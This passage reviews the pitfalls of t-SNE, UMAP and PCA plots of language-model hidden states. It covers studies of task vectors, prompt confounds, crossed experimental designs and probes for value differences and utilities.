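Adding 1,100 points far from the articles did not degrade the clusters. t-SNE tends to hide outliers because each point's affinities sum to 1 however distant its neighbours are, which always pulls an outlier towards the other points. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for large datasets, the gap between a single outlier and the other points on a finished plot can't exceed about 3.3 times the diameter of those other points (or 3.3 units, if the diameter is less than 1). In practice the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the diameter. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the others. PCA would therefore be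 better for finding malformed prompts among the hidden states.

### Clusters that the plot misses

t-SNE can also fail to show clusters that are present. Yang and colleagues found five such datasets, ranging from 58,000 sensor readings from a space shuttle to 11 million simulated particle collisions. They sorted each table of affinities by cluster and found the high values concentrated inside the clusters, so the information was there for t-SNE to use. Three of the plots looked like a diamond made of many small fragments, and the other two like a ball with no clear divisions.

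The researchers tried to reveal the main clusters in the three smallest cases by varying the perplexity from 10 to 150, changing the shape of the t-distribution and using two other optimisation algorithms, but none of these changes worked. The other algorithms usually reached a lower value of the objective C than standard t-SNE. A different method, stochastic cluster embedding, showed the clusters clearly, although its layouts had a higher C. The run with the lowest C therefore does not always show the clusters most faithfully.

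Clusters can be missing from a t-SNE plot because of the data, the perplexity or the final layout. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) distinguishes these causes with two measures calculated from the affinities before the layout step. A point's precision is the share of its total affinity that goes to points with the same label. Its recall is the fraction of all points with that label to which it has nonzero affinity. If both are high and the clusters are missing from the plot, the layout step is responsible. If precision is low at every perplexity, the labels don't match the neighbourhoods in the data.

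Recall may also explain why the clusters in Yang and colleagues' examples broke into fragments. With a perplexity of 30, most implementations link each point to about 90 others, which is around 1% of a cluster of 10,000, so little holds the cluster together. In a study with 50 prompts per task, 90 links are enough to connect each prompt to every other prompt for the same task, so fragmentation is probably less likely.

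### Plots that change between runs, and noise that does not

The t-SNE algorithm can stop at many different layouts. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, studied data spread evenly in all directions around a centre, which have no clusters. Assuming two unproved conjectures, they showed that the t-SNE objective for such data has infinitely many critical points (layouts where the gradient is zero), even when rotated or reflected copies of a layout are counted as one. Some of these layouts contain false clusters. Gradient descent won't necessarily end at one of them, because not every critical point is a minimum, but their number helps to explain why the starting layout matters so much.

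t-SNE can distort even a straight line. Linderman and Steinerberger ran it with its usual settings on points along a line in three dimensions. From a random start, pieces of the line became entangled early on, and the algorithm could not untangle them. If hidden states lay along a line in order of value difference, a random start could break up that order in the same way. Starting from a PCA layout, as Kobak and Berens recommend, reduces this risk.

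Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, measured how much UMAP plots change from run to run. They ran UMAP with its default settings up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets and aligned every plot with the first before comparing them. The plots were almost the same each time for some datasets and varied a great deal for others. For one synthetic dataset of circles in three dimensions, even the number of apparent clusters changed.

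They also found that a plot can be stable and wrong. UMAP drew patches of high and low density in a three-dimensional Gaussian cloud, which has no structure apart from being denser towards the middle. The patches were nearly the same every time, and the median of 1,000 runs was almost identical to a single run. Every run used the same sample of points, with the same accidental gaps and clumps. Changing the random seed therefore tests whether a pattern depends on the algorithm's random choices, but not whether it would survive a new sample of prompts. The researchers could expose some of the false patterns by adding a little noise to the data before each run.

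These experiments did not include t-SNE, but the same reasoning applies. With a PCA start, t-SNE makes few random choices, so repeated runs will usually agree whether or not the pattern is real. False patterns can also take forms other than clusters. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists non-existent trajectories among the known artefacts of t-SNE and UMAP, and on a plot coloured by value difference, a false trajectory could look like a gradient.

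### The dispute over using the plots

Biologists who study gene activity in single cells have argued most about whether to use such plots at all. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data, and that the plots are counter-productive even for exploration. They compared making such plots to forcing the data into the shape of an elephant, and recommend instead methods designed around a particular hypothesis.

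Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that these conclusions depended on inadequate measures of quality. They agree that t-SNE and UMAP lose the original distances. But they measured whether neighbours and cells of the same class stayed together, and found that the plots retained useful biological information. For hidden states, their defence covers claims about which points are neighbours, but not claims about how far apart two tasks are.

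Switching to another kind of two-dimensional plot may not solve the problem. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) covers every possible method of placing points so that neighbours are close together and non-neighbours are farther apart. For the vast majority of possible neighbour networks, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points. This is often true even when the data have obvious clusters, because the result concerns individual neighbours, not whole clusters.

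The theorem is less restrictive for small studies. For 400 points with ten neighbours each, the paper's formula gives a minimum of less than one dimension, which doesn't rule out an accurate flat map. The theorem also describes typical networks, and the neighbours in a real set of prompts may form a much simpler pattern. But it does show that no future method can keep all neighbourhoods intact on a flat map for every large dataset.

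The property that produces impostors may also be useful. According to Bergam and colleagues, who trace the idea to earlier work by Lee and Verleysen, disregarding a constant in the squared distances may help to filter out high-dimensional noise. Suppose the two groups, with squared distances of 1 within groups and 4 between them, sit in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and every coordinate of every point receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise adds about 2 × 4,096 × 0.01 ≈ 82 to each squared distance. This lowers the silhouette score from 0.5 to below 0.02, but the constant 82 does not affect t-SNE. The noise also varies between pairs, with a standard deviation of about 1.8, but this is smaller than the difference of 3 between the two squared distances. In Bergam and colleagues' test, plots of two Gaussian clouds looked much the same in 250 dimensions as in 4,000,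 although the distances became more alike as the dimensions increased.

Whether t-SNE is exaggerating clusters or removing noise therefore depends on the source of the constant. In hidden states, much of it may come from the names, numbers and wording specific to each prompt. A researcher may want to ignore these differences when testing only whether the hidden states contain any trace of the task, but needs to measure them before claiming that task is the main thing distinguishing the hidden states.

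de Bodt and colleagues, a group of 21 specialists, defend the plots as tools for exploration. They compare them to microscopes, which can reveal things nobody had thought to look for. Their own plots had exposed clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, and such plots can also reveal duplicated samples and wrong labels. They add that clustering algorithms involve subjective choices as well and may distort the data even more, since they force every point into a category, yet they attract less criticism.

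In an example from the same review, t-SNE and UMAP plots of 3,450 human genomes formed clusters by recent ancestry. A child whose parents came from different continents could appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two, a distortion that makes populations look more distinct than they are. Similarly, a prompt that belongs partly to two tasks could appear inside one task's cluster.

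Drawing a t-SNE plot of hidden states is reasonable when the researcher is exploring and doesn't know what it will show. Colouring the points by task and presenting the clusters as proof is harder to justify, because the researcher is then testing a hypothesis. De Bodt and colleagues advise against using these plots to support definitive statements about data, and recommend doing any classification, regression or clustering on higher-dimensional vectors. A silhouette score calculated from the plot's coordinates has the same weakness as the plot.

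## Do hidden states separate by task?

Hidden states from different tasks form separate groups in many language models, and several studies support this with measurements that don't depend on the plot. The cause of the grouping is harder to establish, because prompts for different tasks usually also differ in wording, length and answer format, and any of these could produce the same clusters.

### Task vectors

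A language model can often work out a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model may answer "Yellow", although the prompt never asks for colours. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposes that the model compresses the examples into a single hidden state, the task vector, and then applies it to the query, which here is "Corn".

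To extract a task vector, they gave the model several demonstrations, a query and an arrow, and recorded the final arrow's hidden state at a middle layer. Because that hidden state could also contain information about the query, they used a dummy query, such as "Plum", in place of the one they wanted the model to answer. They tried each layer and kept the one that gave the best accuracy when they inserted the vector into a new prompt.

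The study covered 18 tasks, including translating French words, naming capital cities and picking the first letter in a list. For the t-SNE plot, the researchers extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, changing the demonstrations and the dummy query each time. Each task formed its own cluster. Clusters for tasks of the same type, such as translation, also appeared near one another, but this is weaker evidence because t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve distances between clusters.

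The researchers also compared distances between the original vectors. Vectors for the same task were closer to one another than to vectors for other tasks, so the grouping was not an artifact of the projection.

They then tested whether the model uses these vectors. They gave it a new query and an arrow with no demonstrations, and replaced the arrow's hidden state with a task vector, which is called patching. Across seven models, patching preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy reached with demonstrations. Without demonstrations or patching, accuracy was 10–20%. In another test, the prompt demonstrated one task and the patched vector came from a different one. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from prompts that turned them into "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

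Some individual results are less convincing. When the demonstrations were for giving the last letter in a list and the patched vector was for giving the first, the model gave the first letter 78% of the time. But the three LLaMA models gave the first letter 77–96% of the time even without demonstrations, so a patch that only erased the demonstrated task might have had the same effect. The reverse case is stronger evidence, because LLaMA 7B gave the last letter 3% of the time without demonstrations and 100% of the time with the patched vector. All the tasks had one-token answers, and Hendel and colleagues caution that more complex tasks may need more than one vector.

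*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) combines the same two methods to study small transformers trained on sequences with different transition rules. The t-SNE plots showed clusters for individual rules forming during training. The researchers then patched in task vectors that conflicted with the rest of the sequence to test whether the model's predictions relied on them.

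### Before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model further on many tasks phrased as instructions. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B this way on more than 60 datasets, grouped into task types such as translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis. To study how tuning changed the model, they used t-SNE to plot the last token's hidden states at each layer, before and after tuning.

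In layer 1, the two models had similar clusters. Between layers 10 and 15, the tuned model's clusters became more distinct than the original's, and the difference grew in later layers.

Outside the plot, the researchers compared both models with specialists, which were copies of Llama 2 that they had tuned on one dataset each. Let Y contain one model's hidden states for a set of prompts, with one row per prompt, and let Z contain the other model's. From these they calculated K = YYᵀ and L = ZZᵀ, which record how similar each pair of prompts is within each model. After centring both tables, the measure, called centred kernel alignment, is

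CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) × tr(LL))

where tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. The result is 1 when the two models arrange the prompts in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale.

The original Llama 2 was already similar to the specialists for sentiment analysis and closed-book questions, but much less so for translation and summarisation. After tuning, the model was similar to all the specialists in layers 10–15 and stayed fairly similar in later layers. From the middle layers onwards, it also took more principal components to account for 99% of the variance in the tuned model's hidden states. The sharp change at layers 10–15 did not appear on seven tasks that the researchers had left out of the tuning.

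These CKA measurements support the claim that tuning changes the middle layers, but they don't measure how far apart the tasks are. The researchers calculated CKA separately for each task, so a model's hidden states could match those of every specialist and still overlap across tasks. The evidence that tuning separates the tasks more clearly therefore comes mainly from the plots.

Tuning may also strengthen distinctions that already exist. Bigoulaeva and colleagues trained linear probes to identify tasks, and the probes worked on both base models and models with further training, so the tasks were linearly separable before that training.

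### Clusters that merge or change places

Dutta, Ansari and Das (2025), in *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation*, examined how task vectors change as a prompt gains demonstrations. They had Llama 3 and Pythia-2.8B judge whether one number is less than another, whether one binary number is less than another, and whether one number divides another. They varied the number of demonstrations from 10 to 100 and extracted ten vectors at each setting.

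The t-SNE plots each cover a single task, with one cluster for each number of demonstrations in the prompt. The clusters were fairly distinct with up to 30 demonstrations. In Llama 3, they began to overlap at about 40 demonstrations for the less-than task and merged after about 60 for divisibility. The plots therefore show that prompts of different lengths become harder to tell apart, but they give no evidence that different tasks merge.

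Dutta and colleagues interpret the overlap as a limit on what the model can represent. They prove that, in a simplified form of attention, demonstrations can add at most d independent directions, where d is the number of entries in a hidden state. But d is 2,560 for Pythia-2.8B, and 100 short demonstrations probably contain no more than about 1,000 tokens, so the theorem doesn't explain why clusters would merge at 40 or 60 demonstrations. Accuracy did level off in many of their experiments, but for Llama 3 on the less-than task it didn't do so until about 115 demonstrations.

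Overlapping text may be a simpler explanation. The less-than demonstrations followed a fixed order (1 < 2, 2 < 3 and so on), so a 20-example prompt shared half its demonstrations with a 10-example prompt, while a 100-example prompt shared 90% of its demonstrations with a 90-example prompt. The ten prompts in each group differed only in the query, which would make the groups compact. Because the perplexity was 10 and each point had only nine others in its group, t-SNE also had to give some weight to points from other groups.

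*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* compares three versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and their ranking by cluster clarity differs between two plots. In a plot of four tasks with a perplexity of 5, the middle-sized gpt2 had clearer clusters than the larger gpt2-medium. In a plot of three tasks with a perplexity of 3, gpt2-medium had the clearest clusters and the smallest model, distilgpt2, had the most overlap.

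A linear probe identified the three tasks with 67% accuracy in distilgpt2, 60% in gpt2 and 73% in gpt2-medium. Guessing among three equally common tasks would give about 33%. The probe did worst on gpt2, while the three-task plot looked least separated for distilgpt2, although the paper treats the two results as agreeing. In a separate layer-by-layer analysis, accuracy was near 90% in gpt2-medium's final layers, so differences of a few points between the models may not mean much.

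### Where task vectors lie

Researchers have since tried to define task vectors more exactly. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences generated by hidden tasks. In the simplest experiment, each task was a biased die and the model had to predict the next roll. They define a task vector as the average hidden state for that task after a long sequence, minus the average for all tasks. If the theory holds, then after a long sequence

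hidden state ≈ overall average + task vector + vector for the current token

In the dice experiment, the task and the current token accounted for at least 97.5% of the variation in hidden states at the end of the sequence, in every layer. Adding separate effects for task and token described the hidden states less well elsewhere. In the last layer of a model trained on sequences in which each token depends on the previous one, about half of the variation that task and token explained came from particular combinations of the two.

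Earlier in a sequence, when the evidence still fits several tasks, the hidden state is close to a weighted average of their task vectors. The weights closely followed the probability of each task given the sequence so far. When the researchers replaced these weights with random ones, the model's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of tasks. In the dice experiment, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions and that mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

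Yan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 word tasks such as translation and finding antonyms. For one plot, they projected hidden states onto the plane of a triangle whose corners are three task vectors from Qwen2.5-7B. As prompts gained demonstrations, their hidden states moved towards the corner for the correct task. A plot of prompts with few demonstrations may therefore show points between tasks because the prompts contain too little evidence to identify the task.

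The researchers also tested unusual versions of the tasks, with the input word or the answer altered. The hidden states for these were almost perpendicular to the plane. Projecting them onto it would put them near the centre of the triangle, which could be misread as uncertainty among the three familiar tasks. To prevent this, the researchers sized each point by how much of its hidden state lay in the plane. They did not intervene on the pretrained models, so their causal evidence comes only from the small transformers.

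Tasks that differ by a numerical value need not form clusters. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studied tasks that add a fixed number k to an input. On a PCA plot, the task vectors for different values of k lay along a line, whether there were 4, 8 or 16 values.

### What else could produce the clusters

The formula from Yan and colleagues helps show why two prompts that end in different tokens can have different final hidden states even when the task is the same. Hendel and colleagues reduced this effect by ending every prompt with an arrow and using the same layout for every task.

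Zhao and colleagues controlled less for wording. They used ten instruction templates for each dataset, so no single phrase stood for a whole dataset. But the templates described particular tasks, so wording still differed between tasks. The model has done very little processing by layer 1, so the similar clusters there before and after tuning could easily reflect the words near the end of the prompt.

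Hidden states may also cluster by the kind of answer the model is predicting. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) discusses the finding that when a task vector is passed directly through a model's output layer, the most likely tokens often belong to the task's set of answers. In Hendel and colleagues' results for GPT-J, the vector for naming capitals gave "London", "Paris" and "Berlin", and the vector for "-ing" forms gave "getting", "storing" and "working". A cluster could therefore mean that the model is predicting a city, without showing that it has identified the relation between a country and its capital.

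In Hendel and colleagues' letter tasks, picking the first letter and picking the last letter each had their own cluster, even though both tasks use the same kinds of list and have the same kinds of answer. Neither vocabulary nor answer type explains that result well.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, found that hidden states can separate by question format. They put 40 school science questions into two forms, one with four answer options and one that asked for a free response. They then made a t-SNE plot of the last token's hidden states at each layer of several models, including Llama 2 7B. The two formats separated clearly in the early layers and moved closer together towards the final layers, although some models also had a clear separation in a middle layer.

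The questions had the same content in both formats, so subject matter can't explain the clusters. But the multiple-choice prompts were longer and included the options and an extra instruction after the question. The free-response prompts had no added instruction, so the last token came from different text in each format. Choosing an option is also arguably a different task from writing an answer. In a separate test on 100 medical questions, the correlation between GPT-4's correctness in the two formats was only 0.39. The plots show that the models distinguish the two kinds of prompt, but not which difference is responsible.

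Colouring the same plot by more than one property can expose a confound. *Probing Intrinsic Medical Task Relationships* (2026) coloured points by task and then by dataset for models that process medical images, and found that points from CLIP, a general-purpose image model, tended to group by image and dataset instead of by task. This check works only if the properties vary separately. If every task has its own template, colouring by task and by template will show the same clusters.

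### A crossed design

A crossed design uses every task with every template. Suppose a researcher gives a model lists of three letters and sets four tasks: return the first letter, the last letter, the earliest in the alphabet, or the latest in the alphabet. For the list "k, t, b", the answers are k, b, b and t. Every task uses the same inputs, and two of the tasks have the same answer for this list.

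The researcher can convey each task through demonstrations, so no prompt needs a word such as "first" or "last". The four templates could use different labels for the list and the answer, such as "Input" and "Output" or "Question" and "Answer". Every prompt should have the same number of demonstrations and end in the same token, such as a colon. Combining 25 lists, four tasks and four templates gives 400 prompts.

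Without crossing tasks and templates, a researcher can't tell how much of the distance between two tasks' hidden states comes from the task. Suppose task A appears only in template 1 and task B only in template 2. If changing the task moves a hidden state by 3 units and changing the template moves it by 4 units at a right angle to that, the two tasks' hidden states are √(3² + 4²) = 5 units apart. They would also be 5 units apart if the model ignored the task and changing the template moved the hidden state by 5 units.

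In the crossed design, the hidden states for two tasks in the same template are 3 units apart, and those for the same task in two templates are 4 units apart. A plot might group the points by template even though the hidden states also distinguish the tasks. Because each template contains every task equally often, subtracting each template's average hidden state in this example removes the template difference and leaves the 3-unit difference between tasks.

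The plot could have several outcomes:

| Pattern in the plot | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Clusters by task, with templates mixed together | The template can't explain the clusters, and task has more influence on the neighbourhoods |
| Clusters by template, with tasks mixed together | Template has more influence, but the hidden states may still distinguish tasks |
| A cluster for each combination of task and template | Both matter, and the task may or may not look the same in different templates |
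| No clear clusters | The plot doesn't settle the question, and a linear probe may still find the tasks |

Each half of the design is informative by itself. If several tasks still form separate clusters when they share a template, differences between templates can't be the cause. If the clusters disappear, they probably came from the format. If one task written in several templates forms clusters as distinct as those for different tasks, clear clusters alone are poor evidence that a model has recognised the task.

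Measuring distances between the original hidden states can clarify the third outcome. For each prompt, the researcher finds the closest hidden state among the 300 prompts in other templates and checks whether it comes from a prompt with the same task. 75 of the 300 prompts share the task, so the chance rate is 25%. A much higher rate would mean that the model represents the task similarly across templates. The letters can't raise the rate, because every list appears equally often with every task.

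The researcher should also record accuracy for each combination. If a model can't do a task in one template, its hidden states may differ there because it has failed to recognise the task. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* tested one sentiment task in three prompt styles and compared only accuracy. Accuracy was similar when the labels were "positive" and "negative", but gpt2-medium did much worse when they were "good" and "bad".

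### Can clusters show that a model knows which actions apply?

Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor (2024), in *What's the Plan?*, draw a stronger conclusion from a t-SNE plot. They trained part of Flan-T5, a small language model, to rank possible actions for a planning program. In one test problem, a ferry carries cars one at a time between five locations, with actions such as "board car1 loc1" and "sail loc1 loc2".

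The researchers plotted the model's vectors for the actions and coloured each by the ferry's location at the time of the action. The colours formed clear clusters, and the researchers concluded that the model had learned the concept of applicable actions, meaning those possible in the current situation.

The plot supports the claim that the model groups actions by location, which is relevant because the ferry can't board a car at a location where it isn't present. However, the text of the actions names locations, so the model could form these groups from the words alone. Its training also encouraged it to notice these words, since the researchers used incorrect actions with altered cars and locations as negative examples.

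More seriously, the model processes each action separately from the current situation, so its vector for "board car1 loc1" is the same whether car 1 is at location 1, at location 3 or already on the ferry. Boarding is possible only in the first case, and only if the ferry is also at location 1 and empty. The action vectors alone therefore can't encode whether an action is currently possible, even if they form clear clusters.

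The full system compares actions with the current situation, but a separate planning tool first removes the impossible ones, so the model only has to rank the rest. The system solved every ferry problem in the tests, but this is weak evidence that the model understands which actions apply. A simple rule that counted completed goals also solved all the larger ferry problems when the researchers combined it with the same type of search.

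A second plot is more relevant because it shows vectors for whole situations, including the goals. Situations with the same next action in a reference plan tended to cluster, which Hirsch and colleagues interpret as evidence that the model takes the goals into account. But the situations came from five training problems, and the model had learned during training to match situations with those next actions. The clusters could reflect memorised examples or simple features such as the ferry's location.

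A direct test of the claim could use new problems in which the ferry stays at one location while the cars' positions and the ferry's load vary. The model should then score actions higher when they become possible and lower when they become impossible. Hirsch and colleagues ran a related test on seven larger models, but not on the Flan-T5 model in the plots. Each model had to pick the one possible action from four. On the ferry problems, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 84% of the time and Llama 2 70B 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

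## Do hidden states encode how much better one option is than another?

Researchers have found signals in the hidden states of several language models that track how much better one option is than another. Most of this evidence comes from regressions and linear probes, and the few plots use PCA or multidimensional scaling. The findings depend on how a study measures value and, in one experiment, on how the prompt describes past payoffs. A signal that seems to track a value difference may instead track only the value of one option, or the answer the model is about to give.

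### Option value, value difference and upcoming choice

Four choices between a gamble and a sure payment, valued by their expected payoffs, show how the three quantities can come apart:

| Prompt | Value of gamble | Value of sure payment | Value difference | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 10 | Gamble |
| 2 | 90 | 80 | 10 | Gamble |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 30 | Gamble |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | −10 | Sure payment |

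Prompts 1 and 2 have the same value difference, although both options are worth much more in prompt 2. Prompts 1, 3 and 4 offer the same gamble. A model that always takes the better option makes the same choice in prompts 1, 2 and 3.

If a study used only prompts 1, 3 and 4, a hidden state that recorded nothing but the sure payment would predict the value difference perfectly. To avoid this, a researcher can vary both options independently and fit the activity of each unit (each entry in the hidden state) as

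activity = a × V(gamble) + b × V(sure payment) + c

For a unit that encodes the value difference, a and b are equal in size and opposite in sign. For a unit that encodes only the gamble's value, b is zero. If a and b are equal and have the same sign, the unit reflects how good the whole situation is.

A linear probe on the full hidden state is less informative because it can recover the difference in value even if the model never compared the options. If one weighted sum of the hidden state gives the value of the gamble and another gives the value of the sure payment, the difference between them is also a weighted sum, which the probe can learn.

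The upcoming choice is hardest to rule out as the explanation for a signal when a model chooses well. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, GPT-5-nano took the gamble in 99.9% of trials where it had the higher expected value and 0.2% where it had the lower. A signal for the choice would therefore look almost the same as a signal for the sign of the value difference. Trials with equal expected values can help distinguish them. GPT-5-nano took the gamble in only 14% of these, so its choices leaned strongly against gambling even though the value difference was zero. A researcher can also compare trials that lead to the same choice, such as prompts 1 and 3. If a signal differs between them, it contains more than the choice, although it might still reflect the model's confidence in its answer.

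### Absolute and relative value in a slot-machine task

*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) tests hidden states for two kinds of value difference at once. It adapts slot-machine experiments from human psychology, in which the player tries to earn as much as possible. The prompt labels each machine with a letter and lists the payoffs from earlier rounds.

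The version used to study hidden states has eight machines in four fixed pairs. During a learning phase, the model repeatedly chooses between the two machines in a pair and then sees what both paid. A transfer test then presents all 28 possible pairings without feedback.

A machine's absolute value is its average payoff. Its relative value depends on whether it usually paid more or less than the machine it was paired with. For example, one machine pays $18 on average and is the better of its pair, while another pays $33 and is the worse of its pair. When the transfer test offers these two together, choosing by absolute value means picking the $33 machine, and choosing by relative value means picking the $18 machine.

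In ten of the 28 pairings, the machine with the higher absolute value also has the higher relative value. In six, it has the lower relative value, and in the other twelve, both machines have the same relative value. An agent that always picked the machine with the higher average payoff would therefore choose the one with the higher relative value in 10 of the 16 pairings where relative values differ, or 62.5%.

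The researchers used a standard prompt, which listed the payoffs neutrally, and a comparison prompt, which also explicitly compared the two payoffs in each round. Across five versions of the task and four chat models, the comparisons raised accuracy in the learning phase from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered it in the transfer test from 77.1% to 73.4%.

Hayes and colleagues describe this behaviour with a formula for the subjective value of a payoff:

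v = (1 − ω) × absolute score + ω × relative score

The absolute score places the payoff between 0 and 1 on the range of all payoffs so far. The relative score uses only the payoffs in that round, so with two machines the higher payoff gets 1 and the lower gets 0. In this version, payoffs ran from about $12 to $39, so a payoff of $18 has an absolute score of 6/27, or 0.22, and a payoff of $21 has 0.33. If the $18 beat its partner and the $21 lost to its partner, the $18 has the higher subjective value whenever ω is above 0.1. The average fitted ω was 0.11 with the standard prompt and 0.26 with the comparison prompt. In a smaller test with two pairs, GPT-4 had to choose between a machine averaging $18, the better of its pair, and one averaging $21, the worse of its pair. It picked the $21 machine once in 57 experiments.

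The researchers examined the hidden states of gemma-7b, a model not fine-tuned for chat. They ran it through the task 100 times with each prompt and recorded the last token's hidden state at the final layer in every transfer trial. They fitted a separate regression for each of the 3,072 units, using the differences in absolute and relative value between the two machines to predict the unit's activity.

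| Result for gemma-7b | Standard prompt | Comparison prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Units with a significant effect of absolute value difference | 19% | 2% |
| Units with a significant effect of relative value difference | 3% | 72% |
| Choices of the machine with higher relative value | 61% | 91% |

Each machine was equally good under both prompts, so the change in the hidden states came from how the prompt presented the payoffs. A researcher who tested only one prompt might conclude that gemma-7b barely encodes absolute value (from the comparison prompt) or relative value (from the standard prompt).

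The percentages count units and don't measure how accurately the whole hidden state encodes each difference. The researchers used a very conservative significance threshold, and a linear probe might still combine many weak effects into a good estimate of absolute value. However, the average effect sizes support the same pattern, with relative value having the larger effect under the comparison prompt and absolute value under the standard prompt.

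It is less clear that the 72% figure reflects valuation. The model predicts the next token directly from the final layer, and with the comparison prompt it chose the machine with the higher relative value 91% of the time. The regressions had no term for this choice, so many of these units may have tracked which machine the model was about to name. Adding the choice as a third predictor, or repeating the analysis in earlier layers, would help settle this.

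The experiment also doesn't show what a plot of these hidden states would look like. Even if an effect is present in most units, it may be small compared with other variation and so have little influence on which points are neighbours in a t-SNE plot.

### Predicting human choices with Arithmetic-GPT

An earlier study, *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, used hidden states to predict what people choose. The researchers trained Arithmetic-GPT, a small model with about 10 million parameters, on a million equations such as "0.5*100=+50". They chose the probabilities and amounts to match how often such numbers occur in real life.

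For each choice between options A and B, the researchers took three vectors from the model's final layer, one each for A's expected value, B's expected value, and the difference between them. A logistic regression then combined the vectors to predict the proportion of people who chose each option. The researchers gave the model the calculations as arithmetic, so the third vector isn't evidence that a model would subtract one value from the other when it reads an ordinary description of a choice.

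The study compared several predictors on choices13k, a collection of about 13,000 gambling problems with human answers. The last column gives results for problems not used in the fitting, where the study reports them.

| Predictor | Variance in human choices explained | On left-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT trained without correct answers | 61.4% | 38.5% |
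| Untrained Arithmetic-GPT | 21.0% | 33.1% |
| Difference in expected value | 31.6% | – |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% | – |
| LLaMA-3-70B hidden states, problems in words | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| LLaMA-3-70B's own answer probabilities | 14.2% | – |
| Neural network trained on human choices | 82.7% | 62.3% |

The gap between 70.8% and 31.6% is hard to interpret by itself. The difference in expected value is a single number, while the three vectors contain 960 numbers, which the regression can combine into many other functions of the payoffs and probabilities. The untrained model is a better control because its vectors are just as long. Its weights are random, but its hidden states still preserve some information about the numbers in the prompt. On left-out problems, training raised the result from 33.1% to 57.7%, a smaller gain than the main figures suggest. Most of this gain seems to come from learning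 correct arithmetic, since the model trained without correct answers reached only 38.5%.

The study also includes one-dimensional plots. The researchers recorded vectors for amounts from −300 to 300 and reduced each vector to one number with multidimensional scaling. They then plotted this number against the original amount. The curve flattened for large gains and large losses and was steeper for losses than for gains. Prospect theory, a standard psychological account of risky choice, describes people's valuations with a curve of the same shape:

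u(x) = x^α for gains, and u(x) = −λ|x|^β for losses

The curve that best fit the plot had α = 0.42, β = 0.45 and λ = 1.4. With this α, doubling a gain increases its subjective value by only about 34%. Human studies typically find α and β between 0.5 and 0.9 and λ of about 2.25, so the fitted curve has a similar shape but shows weaker loss aversion. Plots for probabilities and delays also resembled human curves.

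Each plot shows single numbers, not options or value differences. Multidimensional scaling approximately preserves distances, so a flat stretch of the curve means the model has similar hidden states for those amounts. This could be because large amounts were rare in the training equations. A version of the model trained on evenly distributed numbers had less human-like curves, yet it explained 69.3% of the variance in choices13k, almost as much as the main version. The human-like curves therefore can't account for much of the model's success in predicting people's choices.

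Predicting people's choices from hidden states also doesn't show how the model itself values the options. LLaMA-3-70B's hidden states explained 66.2% of the variance in human choices, while the probabilities it gave to its own answers explained 14.2%. The regression finds the combination of hidden-state entries that best predicts human choices, but the model may not use that combination itself. The network trained on human choices predicted them best even though it received only the features of each problem, so any vector that preserves the payoffs and probabilities could be a good starting point for predicting them. Testing the model's own valuation requires a target such as its own choices.

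### Values inferred from the model's own choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this kind of target. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. From the choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how strongly the model favours it. They represent a utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability that a model prefers x to y is

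P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.25, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

The researchers then trained linear probes to predict these means and variances from the hidden states for individual outcomes. The probes accounted for a model's choices better as model size increased, and in large models they did so almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices.

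These probes estimate each option's value from a separate hidden state. The researchers can subtract one estimate from the other to predict a choice, but neither hidden state needs to contain a comparison.

A probe might also succeed by detecting the topic of a prompt. If a model tends to choose mathematics tasks, for instance, a probe that detects mathematics will predict some of its preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose which of two tasks to carry out, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a linear probe on 4,000 tasks presented one at a time.

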